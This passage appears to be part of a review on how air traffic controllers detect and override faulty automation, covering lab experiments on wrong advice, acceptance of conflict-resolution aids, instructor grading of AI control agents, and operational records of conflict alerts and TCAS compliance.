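When automation fails to flag a conflict, a person has to find it unprompted. Wrong advice tests people differently because they are already looking at the right aircraft. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues studied wrong advice in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Their 24 participants were mostly young adults, recruited from psychology students and a community pool.

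Participants saw two aircraft at the same altitude approaching a crossing point and had eight seconds to decide whether they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other. Each participant made 2,400 of these decisions, half of them with an aid that displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict". The aid was right 90% of the time, so each participant received wrong advice 120 times. The experimenters told participants that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more than rejecting correct advice, and the payment formula made it nine times as costly.

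| Advice | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| No advice, comparable cases | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| No advice, matched cases | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Wrong advice from the aid raised participants' error rate from 11% to 27% and slowed their correct answers by nearly half a second. They still rejected the wrong advice almost three-quarters of the time, so they were not just copying the aid.

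The aid still helped overall. It was right in 90% of cases, where it raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, and wrong in the other 10%, where it lowered accuracy by 16 points. This works out to about 92% accuracy, compared with 89% for people alone and 90% for the aid alone. If people responded to advice the same way however reliable the aid was, it would stop being useful once it was wrong about 24% of the time.

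To explain the results, Strickland and colleagues used a model called the linear ballistic accumulator. It treats a quick decision as a race between two answers. Evidence for each answer builds up at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold wins. For each answer:

time to threshold = (threshold − starting point) ÷ rate of accumulation

The starting point and the rate vary randomly from one decision to the next, so a person sometimes chooses the wrong answer. Response time also includes the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

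Advice could affect the race by speeding up the answer it recommends (excitation) or slowing down the opposite answer (inhibition). Only excitation, if strong enough, could produce a decision before the person had taken in anything about the aircraft, because with inhibition alone the recommended answer still needs evidence from the screen to reach its threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example of inhibition, that each answer needs one unit of evidence. Two aircraft are in conflict, and evidence for "conflict" builds up at 0.5 units a second while evidence for "no conflict" builds up at 0.2. Without advice, the person correctly answers "conflict" after 2 seconds. If the aid wrongly advises "no conflict" and this slows the evidence for "conflict" to 0.4 units a second, the person still answers correctly, but after 2.5 seconds.

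Suppose the evidence is less clear, with rates of 0.35 for "conflict" and 0.30 for "no conflict". Without advice, the person would correctly answer "conflict" after about 2.9 seconds. If wrong advice reduces the "conflict" rate to 0.25, that answer would take 4 seconds, so the person wrongly answers "no conflict" after 3.3 seconds. Correct advice slows the wrong answer instead. This prevents errors without speeding up the right answer, which matches the nearly identical times of 2.08 and 2.03 seconds.

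The researchers fitted the model to the decisions and found some excitation but much more inhibition. They interpreted this as a way for people to benefit from advice while still deciding for themselves.

In this experiment, people who looked at the evidence usually overruled the machine when its advice was wrong. But looking at the evidence does not cancel the effect of the advice. Wrong advice still makes it harder to judge correctly, especially when a person's own evidence is weak. The experiment contained no borderline cases, because conflicting aircraft would pass within 1.5 miles of each other and the others would stay at least 8.5 miles apart. Wrong advice about a pair expected to pass 4.5 miles apart would presumably be harder to overrule.

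People who gained the most from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. It may therefore be difficult to find or train controllers who get the gains without the losses, and telling controllers to trust the tool less could reduce both.

The result may not hold for a much more accurate aid. The one tested was about as accurate as the participants, who knew that accepting its errors would carry a large penalty. Strickland and colleagues suggested that people might base their decisions entirely on an aid they knew to be more accurate than themselves. Participants were also told which two aircraft to judge, whereas a controller with 20 aircraft on the screen may never examine the pair that the software has wrongly judged safe.

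### When highlighting fails

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) at the University of Western Australia studied that search problem with a more complete simulation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They tested 204 students, who accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off and prevented conflicts. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the others, software resolved the conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Over 90 minutes, both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

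Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, but they did not overlook significantly more of them. This partly supports the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure, although the experiment had no group that faced the same conflicts without automation. Students with highlighting reacted faster but also intervened more often when there was no conflict.

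Every three minutes the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch the next failure were lower by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. The workload result fits the theory that people check less when other tasks need their attention, and it gives reason to doubt that controllers will catch software failures during busy periods.

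Griffiths and colleagues found that students were more likely to catch a failure after their trust in the software had risen. They did not replicate the result of an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 102 students and the same automatic resolution, which had linked rising trust to slower reactions. Asking controllers how much they trust the software would do little to help managers predict who will miss a failure.

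In another experiment from the laboratory, 192 participants had highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and the automation failed only once. The table shows how often participants missed the failure compared with those who had only automatic resolution.

| Automation provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Baseline |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
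| Both | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, participants with highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without it. But if the highlighting failed too, they did worse than participants who had never had it, apparently because they had come to depend on it to know where to look.

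The last row is more surprising because the simpler aid had the worst failure. A theory that ranks tools by their degree of automation would predict the opposite, as would the students' slower reactions to failed resolution in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues. The number of failures may plausibly explain the difference. People who see six failures in 90 minutes have more reason to search among the aircraft that are not highlighted than people who have seen none. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the way controllers can rely on tools that give them no advice. If it is right, a tool that only directs attention could be as dangerous when it fails as one that acts.

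Two tools that use the same faulty flight data may fail together, and when they did, having both made people worse at noticing the failure.

### How well the results apply to control rooms

Automation fails far more often in these experiments than would be acceptable in service. Failures occurred once an hour for the aided students in the 1989 experiment, four times an hour for those tested by Griffiths and colleagues, and about 80 times an hour in the decisions studied by Strickland and colleagues. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes an en route simulation whose advanced automation malfunctioned during the last eight of 24 minutes. A controller in service whose tool missed a conflict once in 55 shifts, as in the earlier example of false alerts, would have about three months to get used to the tool working.

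Experiments with frequent failures probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, where failures are rarer. *Level of automation and failure frequency effects on simulated lunar lander performance* (2014) reports that participants simulating lunar landings, rather than air traffic control, were more likely to identify failures correctly if they had experienced more of them. The level of automation made no significant difference.

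Instructions and payment can have a similar effect. Thackray and Touchstone told students to act as a backup to the aid, and Strickland and colleagues used a payment scheme that heavily penalized people for accepting the aid's mistakes. Unlike a controller near the end of an ordinary shift, people in an experiment may also suspect that something is about to go wrong, because they know they are being tested.

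Other features of the experiments could have made participants perform worse than licensed controllers would. Students had an hour or two of practice and had not learned the fail-safe way of working that makes a missed alert less dangerous. They also had not planned the traffic they were watching.

It is less clear how the lack of real danger affects the results. A controller's mistake can kill people and end a career, while students risk only a small payment, so controllers should be more careful. But being careful may not help much if the problem is how they divide their attention. The experienced controllers in the Free Flight simulation were presumably careful too, although they knew that no real aircraft were at risk.

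Realistic tests need many participants. In service, a failure will usually be the first a controller has seen in a long time, so the first failure in an experiment is the most informative. But each participant has only one first failure, which they either notice or miss. Suppose 18 of 20 people notice it when working by hand, and 14 of 20 when working with an aid. A drop from 90% to 70% would be alarming in a control room, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if the aid had no effect. An experimenter would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, whereas the FAA's conflict probe experiment had eight participants.

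Exposing each participant to more failures gives more data but changes what the experiment measures, because participants learn that the aid is unreliable. This may be why experiments with large samples and rare failures have used students, while detailed simulations with controllers have been small.

Most of this work also concerns software that detects conflicts, while the tools now under development recommend solutions. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* notes that the problems of imperfect alerting are well documented, but that nobody knew how far those findings applied to a system that both detects conflicts and advises on them. NASA separated detection from resolution in simulations where a controller working a sector alone resolved conflicts either with or without helping to detect them, at current traffic levels and with 20% more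 traffic. Adding a single unannounced failure to such a comparison would show more clearly which task a controller needs to keep to notice that the software is wrong.

Thackray and Touchstone thought a definitive answer might require long field studies, with occasional failures introduced under real or highly realistic conditions. Deliberately hiding a conflict from a controller of live traffic would be indefensible, but it could be done more safely in recurrent simulator training. If each controller faced one unexpected failure in an otherwise normal session, a large air traffic organization could record how hundreds of licensed controllers respond to a first failure without recruiting them all for one experiment.

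## Experiments on rejected advice and on designs that support override

Rejecting every recommendation would protect a controller from bad advice, but it would also make the software useless to them. Controllers do reject good advice, and their reluctance to accept it contributed to the failure of several early attempts to introduce software that resolves conflicts. Designers have since tried to make advice more acceptable. Most of their experiments measure whether controllers accept the advice, and few test whether controllers still reject it when it is wrong.

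### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

One suspected cause of the reluctance is that software and people solve conflicts differently. An algorithm may choose the shortest route, while a controller may prefer to put two aircraft on diverging courses, which guarantees that they stay apart. Westin (2017) uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the individual controller's. To find out how much this match matters, the European project MUFASA tested the extreme case, in which the machine's solution is the controller's own.

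Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of 2.5 years of experience. Most worked en route positions. They first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each containing one conflict designed by the researchers. Each controller faced the same conflict four times but did not know it, because the researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points between repetitions.

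The same controllers later handled the traffic again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the recommendations were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were replays of a colleague's solution that was different but also worked. Controllers could accept a recommendation or reject it and do something else.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project.

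The experiment does not show that controllers are prejudiced against machines. If a controller solves a given conflict the same way three times out of four, and rejects any recommendation that differs from today's choice, they will reject 25% of their own old solutions without any prejudice. To isolate prejudice, the researchers would have needed to present some of the same solutions as coming from a person.

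The MUFASA researchers explained in a later paper that some replays of a controller's "own" solutions were averages of what that controller had done over the four repetitions, not exact copies. An average of two good solutions may be one that the controller would never choose. The simulation also ran at four times normal speed and kept every aircraft at the same altitude, so controllers could not resolve a conflict with a climb or descent.

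Since every recommendation worked, no rejection prevented an error, and in that sense the controllers overrode the aid too readily. Replacing one workable solution with another matters little when traffic is light, but in heavy traffic it takes time the controller may need for other aircraft, and every new solution is another chance to make a mistake.

### Inconsistency or distrust of machines

In the follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested several explanations with 14 Swedish controllers. Five were experienced and nine were just starting on-the-job training. The controllers first resolved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, then faced it again two weeks later with recommendations.

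Whether the controllers were consistent depended on how the researchers classified their solutions. One classification considered only whether the controller turned an aircraft to pass behind the other or in front of it. Eleven of the 14 controllers made the same choice at least three times out of four, but about nine would be expected to do so if they had chosen by coin toss, since the probability for each is 62.5%. When the researchers considered both which aircraft a controller turned and in which direction, only three controllers were consistent.

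The controllers also had limited insight into their own habits. Seven usually had the first aircraft pass behind the second, but in a questionnaire afterwards nobody named that as their preferred solution, and four named the opposite.

Westin analysed the manual solutions from all the experiments and concluded that controllers are consistent in their general approach, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not in details such as which way to turn and by how much. A recommendation can therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what the controller would do on a given day. This could explain many of the 61 rejections, although nobody has shown that it explains all of them.

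To test for bias against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from an air traffic controller and others from automation, although the two sets were identical. The controllers rated the "human" recommendations as somewhat safer and closer to what they would have done themselves, and the "automated" ones as riskier. But they rejected only one of 20 recommendations, too few to show whether the label affected their decisions. Even if the 20 responses were independent, one rejection would be compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from nearly zero to 25%, a range that includes the rate in MUFASA.

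The controllers accepted nearly all the recommendations, but two agreed that they had accepted some they disagreed with, and one explained that there was "no reason to distrust them". This attitude was sensible, because the researchers had told everyone beforehand that each recommendation would solve the conflict. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that controllers have examined the advice.

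The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA but could easily be due to chance. The evidence favours inconsistency over prejudice as an explanation for the original result, but mainly because the test for prejudice was too small to detect it.

### Knowing when a tool is unreliable

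If controllers reject good advice because they cannot tell it from bad, it may help to teach them when the tool is likely to fail. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested this for the FAA using a simplified version of traffic managers' work. Traffic managers route flights around bad weather and congestion but do not separate aircraft. The 16 participants came from the FAA's technical centre and had no experience of the job.

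In each scenario, severe weather had closed the planned route of five flights, and participants had four minutes to choose among six alternatives for each. Every route had a score that combined weather, congestion and delay. In most scenarios a tool recommended one or three routes. Participants could look up the figures for any other route, but each request took three seconds.

In reliable scenarios with a single recommendation, the tool picked the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. In unreliable scenarios, it never picked the best route. Half the participants saw three extra training slides that explained how to tell from the algorithm's name and the direction of traffic whether the tool would be reliable.

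The extra training made no difference in quiet scenarios, when participants had time to compare routes themselves. In busy ones, the trained participants scored higher. They also reported relying on the tool much more when it was reliable than when it was not, while the others reported nearly the same reliance in both cases. This supports the earlier argument that people need a sign that the tool has failed in a particular case. However, controllers will rarely have a sign as clear as the one in this experiment, which was always correct and which participants knew before they started.

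Woroch and colleagues designed the study partly to learn how far people follow a tool's recommendations, but they did not report how many recommendations participants followed. The scores combine the effects of rejecting the best route and accepting a worse one, so they do not show which mistake was more common. Participants' own ratings are a poor substitute because they are inconsistent. After each decision, participants rated their reliance on the tool at 5.16 out of 10 in busy scenarios and 5.14 in quiet ones. Asked at the end how likely they had been to use a suggested route, they answered 6.63 for when they were busy and 4.75 for when they were not.

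When the tool was reliable, participants did better with one recommendation than with three. Woroch and colleagues suggest that three may be better when the tool is unreliable, but they found no significant difference in that case.

Telling people only how often a tool is right can make their decisions worse. Woroch and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be correct, for example 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, someone who agrees at random 80% of the time with an aid that is right 80% of the time will be right in only 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they agreed every time. These participants overrode the aid because they knew it made mistakes, but they didn't know which cases to override.

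### How acceptance can hide missed errors

A change can raise acceptance by making controllers better at telling good advice from bad, or by making them more willing to accept both. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, 980 good and 20 bad. Controllers initially reject a quarter of the good advice, roughly as in MUFASA, and 80% of the bad. The designers then try two improvements.

| Version of the aid | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Overall acceptance |
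|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 735 of 980 | 16 of 20 | 73.9% |
| Controllers become more willing to accept | 931 of 980 | 9 of 20 | 94.2% |
| Controllers become better at spotting bad advice | 931 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 93.3% |

An experimenter who recorded only acceptance would slightly prefer the version that lets through 11 bad recommendations to the one that lets through two.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two effects. It measures how well people tell bad advice from good as follows:

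sensitivity = z(share of bad advice rejected) − z(share of good advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is about 1.5 for the original aid (0.84 + 0.67) and stays at about 1.5 when controllers become more willing to accept its advice (−0.13 + 1.64). They judge the advice no better than before but object to it less readily. With the third version, sensitivity rises to about 2.9.

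Controllers are sometimes right to accept recommendations more readily. In the example, doing so avoids 196 needless rejections but lets through seven more bad recommendations, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is less than 28 times as bad as a needless rejection. That could be true for a tool that suggests a landing order, but surely not for one that separates aircraft, where a missed error could kill people and a needless rejection usually adds seconds of work.

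Strategic conformance carries this risk because a controller has less reason to examine advice that looks familiar. An aid that copies a controller's habits will also copy some of their mistakes, as Westin and colleagues accept, and the controller will then agree with the wrong advice. Westin's thesis adds that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

The researchers suggested introducing an aid whose advice closely matches each controller's style, then gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. This might overcome the initial reluctance, but controllers would then extend the trust they had built on familiar advice to unfamiliar advice, which is harder to check.

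### Personalised advice and explanations

SESAR, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, funded a larger experiment called MAHALO. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports usable results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and recommended a change of heading when it found a conflict. They could accept or alter the advice, and in Sweden they could also reject it outright.

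The researchers varied how far the advice resembled the controller's own solutions:

- Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice came from a program that learned to keep aircraft separated with as little deviation as possible, without using any controller's solutions.

The researchers had too few solutions from each controller to train a stable machine-learning model, so they looked for patterns in those solutions and built the personal advice from the patterns.

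Controllers did not consistently favour personal advice, which was modelled on them individually. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimised advice. When the optimised advice came without an explanation, the Italian controllers even rated it as closer to their own preference than the personal advice.

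The distance the advice left between aircraft explains part of this. The optimised advice aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, well above the minimum of 5. Controllers who usually left close to the target distance tended to respond more favourably. A setting for preferred distance might therefore achieve much of what a full model of each controller would.

The experiment also varied transparency, or how much the screen showed about the reasons for the advice. The simplest version showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, and the third also included a written explanation of the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Transparency had no significant overall effect, and if anything controllers responded less favourably when they could see more. In an earlier test, the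 nine Swedish trainees said a richer display made the advice much easier to understand, but they did not accept it more often.

Westin and colleagues argue that this need not count against explanations. A controller who learns that the aid aims for 10 miles can compare this with their own margin and change the heading. On this view, transparency should lower acceptance of unsuitable advice and raise acceptance of suitable advice, so average acceptance does not show whether transparency works. The argument is convincing, but the experiment could not confirm it because the researchers did not deliberately include unsafe advice. They measured acceptance, agreement, workload and response time, but not whether controllers overrode advice correctly.

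In some experiments, the aid really fails. According to Woroch and colleagues, Trapsilawati and co-authors found that participants did better with a conflict resolution aid than without one, even when it succeeded only 80% of the time. In later work, Trapsilawati's group combined such an aid with a vertical display, which shows traffic from the side. Controllers normally read altitudes from the data blocks and have to picture how aircraft will pass above or below each other. Adding the display partly offset the harm done by the aid's first failure.

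This result concerns recovery from a failure, so it is better evidence about override than acceptance rates are. The display may help because it shows the traffic, which people can check the advice against, whereas an explanation mainly shows how the aid reached its answer. However, the display gave only partial protection, and would give less if it used the same faulty data as the aid.

### Handing over whole flights

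Other designers try to reduce how often a controller has to judge a machine's advice. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a Delft thesis, proposes dividing the work by flight. Software would handle some flights completely and the controller would handle the rest in the same airspace, instead of the software doing a growing share of the work on every flight. Maastricht's plan to automate basic traffic follows this approach, and Maastricht controllers took part in the experiments.

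In the first simulation, the controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the suggestions on their screens. Most also rejected giving the automation its own sector and preferred to divide flights according to how they interacted with other flights. In another experiment, controllers rated the complexity of a single flight in a snapshot of real traffic. Their judgements differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights, which suggests that an allocation rule need not be tailored to each controller.

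The final and most realistic simulation compared two such rules, one that assigned flights by their likely interactions and one that assigned them by traffic flow. Controllers preferred the first, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should have the same information about agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise it will too often create conflicts between its own flights and the controller's.

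These findings concern preference, acceptance and efficiency, and don't show whether controllers would catch the software's mistakes. The design changes the task of overriding the software more than it removes it. Controllers would not have to judge a stream of recommendations, and they would stay in practice by handling their own flights. But to correct the software they would have to take a flight back, and to know when to do that they would have to watch the flights the design is meant to let them leave alone.

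Conflicts between a flight managed by software and one managed by a controller are harder to resolve, because the controller and the software each have to predict what the other will do. If both turn their aircraft to solve the same problem, the turns may cancel out. TCAS units avoid this by exchanging their choices, and a shared airspace would need some equivalent exchange between the controller and the software.

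### Controllers with a veto

Under another approach, the software acts unless the controller objects. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant called CODA, designed by researchers at the French civil aviation university ENAC and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. It has three modes:

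- In the manual mode, it monitors the traffic and informs the controller.
- In the light mode, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation.
- In the strong mode, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

The assistant chooses the mode from the current and predicted traffic, the number of tasks, and signs of the controller's state, which may include brain activity and heart rate. Its screen shows who handles each task and gives short reasons for its proposals. The assistant may take over only non-critical tasks, and the controller alone remains responsible for separating aircraft and resolving conflicts.

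That restriction is the main safeguard, because a distracted controller cannot veto an action they overlook. The problem would be worse if the assistant switched to its strong mode because the controller was overloaded or tired, since that is when they are least likely to notice an action that needs a veto. Overlooking an action in a routine task might create some extra work, but overlooking an instruction to an aircraft could lead to a loss of separation.

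Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in workshops with experienced controllers, who helped decide which tasks the assistant could take over, when it should change mode and how much it should explain. The paper therefore reports what controllers would find acceptable, but it does not measure workload, performance or whether controllers veto the right actions.

MUFASA could have provided some evidence on this. In half of its runs, a recommendation took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds, and in the other half it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. But the researchers combined the two conditions before analyzing the results. Even a separate analysis would have shown only whether requiring a veto instead of acceptance changes how often controllers reject workable advice.

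### Instructors grade AI agents

To count correct overrides, researchers first have to decide which advice is wrong. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, offers a demanding standard. Carvell and colleagues adapted a framework called Machine Basic Training from the five-month course that NATS gives new trainees to meet the British regulator's requirements. Instructors then used it to assess AI agents much as they assess trainees.

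Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute simulator exercises that the project had withheld from it. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report on safety, controlling technique, planning, and coordination with other sectors. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and graded each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The tests left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees must also master.

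The assessment was fairly consistent. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they scored agents about as consistently as they scored trainees.

The first agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The second, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths that meet the safety requirements. The team revised Hawk after the first round and tested it again.

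| Agent and test date | Satisfactory areas | Unsatisfactory areas |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling technique, planning, coordination | Safety |

An agent had to be satisfactory in all four areas to pass, and neither was. In grading safety, the assessor found no loss of separation by Falcon in any exercise. The assessor also noted that aircraft had stayed separated throughout Hawk's exercises, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The agents had not worked in the fail-safe way that trainees learn, so a change in the wind or a late response from a pilot could have brought aircraft too close together.

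A researcher who counted only losses of separation would have called all of this good control. The same researcher would conclude that a controller who rejected such an instruction had overridden the machine needlessly, though an instructor would say the controller was right. Experiments that count advice as correct because it keeps two simulated aircraft 5 miles apart may therefore overstate how often controllers reject good advice.

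The tests show that experienced instructors can recognise unsafe control by a machine when watching for it is their only job and they have time to write a report. The tests did not include controllers working alongside the agents and correcting them. A working controller would have to recognise unsafe control while handling traffic, and early enough to change the outcome.

### Separating acceptance from error detection

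An experiment on override would need to mix bad advice with good. Instructors could decide beforehand which recommendations are unsafe, without knowing which version of the aid would present them. Each version would give the same mixture, and the researchers would report separately how often controllers rejected good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. The Swedish study promised participants that every recommendation would work, but the researchers could not make that promise in this experiment.

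To test strategic conformance, the researchers would also have to vary familiarity and safety independently. A controller might usually turn the first aircraft to pass behind the second. In some scenarios that solution would be safe, and in others a third aircraft would make it unsafe. Controllers would also receive safe and unsafe recommendations that they rarely use themselves. If they caught fewer of the unsafe recommendations when the solution was familiar, conformance would be increasing acceptance but reducing safety. MUFASA included only safe recommendations.

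The experiments would also need to record what controllers did after rejecting the advice, because they might replace a bad solution with a worse one. A group working without an aid would show how often controllers produce unsafe solutions by themselves, and so whether they do better with the aid than without it.

Such an experiment would need a large sample for this field, but not an impossible one. In the invented example, a redesign cut the share of controllers who rejected bad advice from 80% to 45%. If each controller received only one piece of bad advice, so that nobody had learned to expect it, researchers would need about 29 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, whereas MAHALO had 32 in total.

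## Operating records and interviews with controllers

Control rooms record their radar data and radio calls, so researchers can look up what controllers did when a real alert sounded. The records show controllers doing their normal work, with errors that no experimenter planted. However, someone has to work out afterwards which alerts were useful.

### What controllers did when an alert sounded

In 2006 FAA managers asked for a study of alerts after controllers seemed not to have responded properly to warnings in a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings. Analysts listened to the radio recordings from five minutes before to five minutes after each alert. They counted any call that addressed the problem as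 a response, even if the controller only told a pilot where the other aircraft was.

| Type of alert | Number examined | No response | Estimated unnecessary or redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alert, approach and tower | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low-altitude warning, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low-altitude warning, approach and tower | 132 | 61% | 87% |

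None of these alerts led to a loss of separation or other reportable error, so the controllers who did nothing seem to have judged correctly. Controllers already expected many of the close passes that set off alerts. Of the aircraft involved in en route conflict alerts, 52% were on special flights such as military exercises or pre-arranged training. In a larger sample from the same study, 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a controller to speak to a pilot and for the aircraft to respond.

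Of the 394 aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received the first one before the alert sounded. When the alert came first, controllers took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft, and 88 seconds to issue an instruction if that was their first response. After low-altitude warnings, they took 38 seconds to issue an instruction. Controllers apparently treat a conflict alert as a reason to keep watching, and decide for themselves when to act.

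The estimates in the last column of the table are probably too high. For en route conflict alerts, the researchers started with the 62% that received no response and added two-thirds of the other 38%, on the grounds that the controller had already acted (62 + 0.67 × 38 ≈ 87). But a controller who has already spoken to a pilot may still need the alert. Controllers gave instructions to 125 of the aircraft in conflict alerts, and in 46 cases the first instruction came after the alert. In 20 of those cases, the controller had already made some other call about the conflict. Some of these controllers may have expected the aircraft to stay apart and changed their minds when the alert sounded.

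Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the lower figures, 62% en route and 44% around airports, as estimates of unnecessary conflict alerts. Even these figures could include alerts that prompted a controller to check two aircraft and correctly decide not to intervene.

Allendoerfer and colleagues compared their results with research suggesting that professionals do better without an alert that is less than 70% reliable. That comparison is doubtful because reliability in such experiments usually includes the times an aid correctly stays silent, whereas the FAA figures cover only alerts that sounded. Accurate software can still produce mostly unwanted alerts, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

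### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore real ones

The FAA study warned, based on research from other fields, that so many nuisance alerts could desensitize controllers. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar data from five American facilities. They classified 497 conflict alerts as true or false, then checked whether an aircraft changed its path, how long this took and whether the two aircraft lost separation.

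Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts more often, respond to them more slowly, or lose separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect. Like the FAA researchers, they found that controllers often acted before the alert.

The early responses may explain the result, because a controller who finds most conflicts unaided doesn't need to believe the alert to deal with them. But this also limits the conclusion. An alert matters most when the controller has overlooked the conflict, and because such cases are rare, average response times mainly reflect conflicts the controller already knew about.

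Five facilities are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. If each facility counts as one observation, the correlation between false alerts and missed responses would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Comparing facilities would also not reveal any loss of attention that affected all five equally.

In 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted properly on it. This is compatible with the FAA's finding of no errors in its full sample of 1,573 conflict alerts. If controllers mishandled one alert in 1,000 with serious consequences, a sample of that size would contain no such case about 21% of the time.

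False alerts can be far more common than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts reviewed the 315 alerts and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there would have had almost no experience of a real one. They had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including a conflict probe and monitors that detect when an aircraft leaves its route or cleared level, according to the same study. Wickens and colleagues' result may not hold at such a facility, since the false alert rate in their data was only 47%.

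### Silencing the alerts

Controllers can override an alert by suppressing it with a few keystrokes or a trackball, but Allendoerfer and colleagues found that they had little incentive to do so. Many alerts end within seconds, so it is easier to wait. A suppressed alert may also fail to come back if the situation gets worse. Supervisors and controllers feared that if an error followed, others would question the decision to suppress the alert and blame the controller.

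The researchers proposed a snooze button for alerts. A controller could silence an alert, but it would return if the aircraft were still in conflict after a set time, such as 20 seconds, or if the predicted loss of separation had become more imminent. Controllers could not silence alerts that were already urgent. This seems better than making the alerts louder, which would add to the irritation without making them more informative. Controllers using one FAA system had already complained that its alarms were too loud even at the lowest volume.

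According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic control providers to switch off their safety systems completely. This spares controllers the distraction but also removes the warnings for conflicts they have missed. Managers have then overridden the alerts for everyone, and individual controllers can no longer choose whether to accept or reject them.

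### How often pilots follow TCAS

A controller may rightly do nothing about a conflict alert, but pilots have to obey a TCAS resolution advisory in all but exceptional cases. Radar can show whether they comply, because the transponder reports the advisory to the ground, and later radar replies show how fast the aircraft climbs or descends.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace for EUROCONTROL. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. In the first edition, pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly after eight seconds and apparently did the opposite of what was instructed in 34%. The international federations of controllers and pilots called the trend "alarming" in their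 *IFATCA IFALPA Joint Statement on TCAS*.

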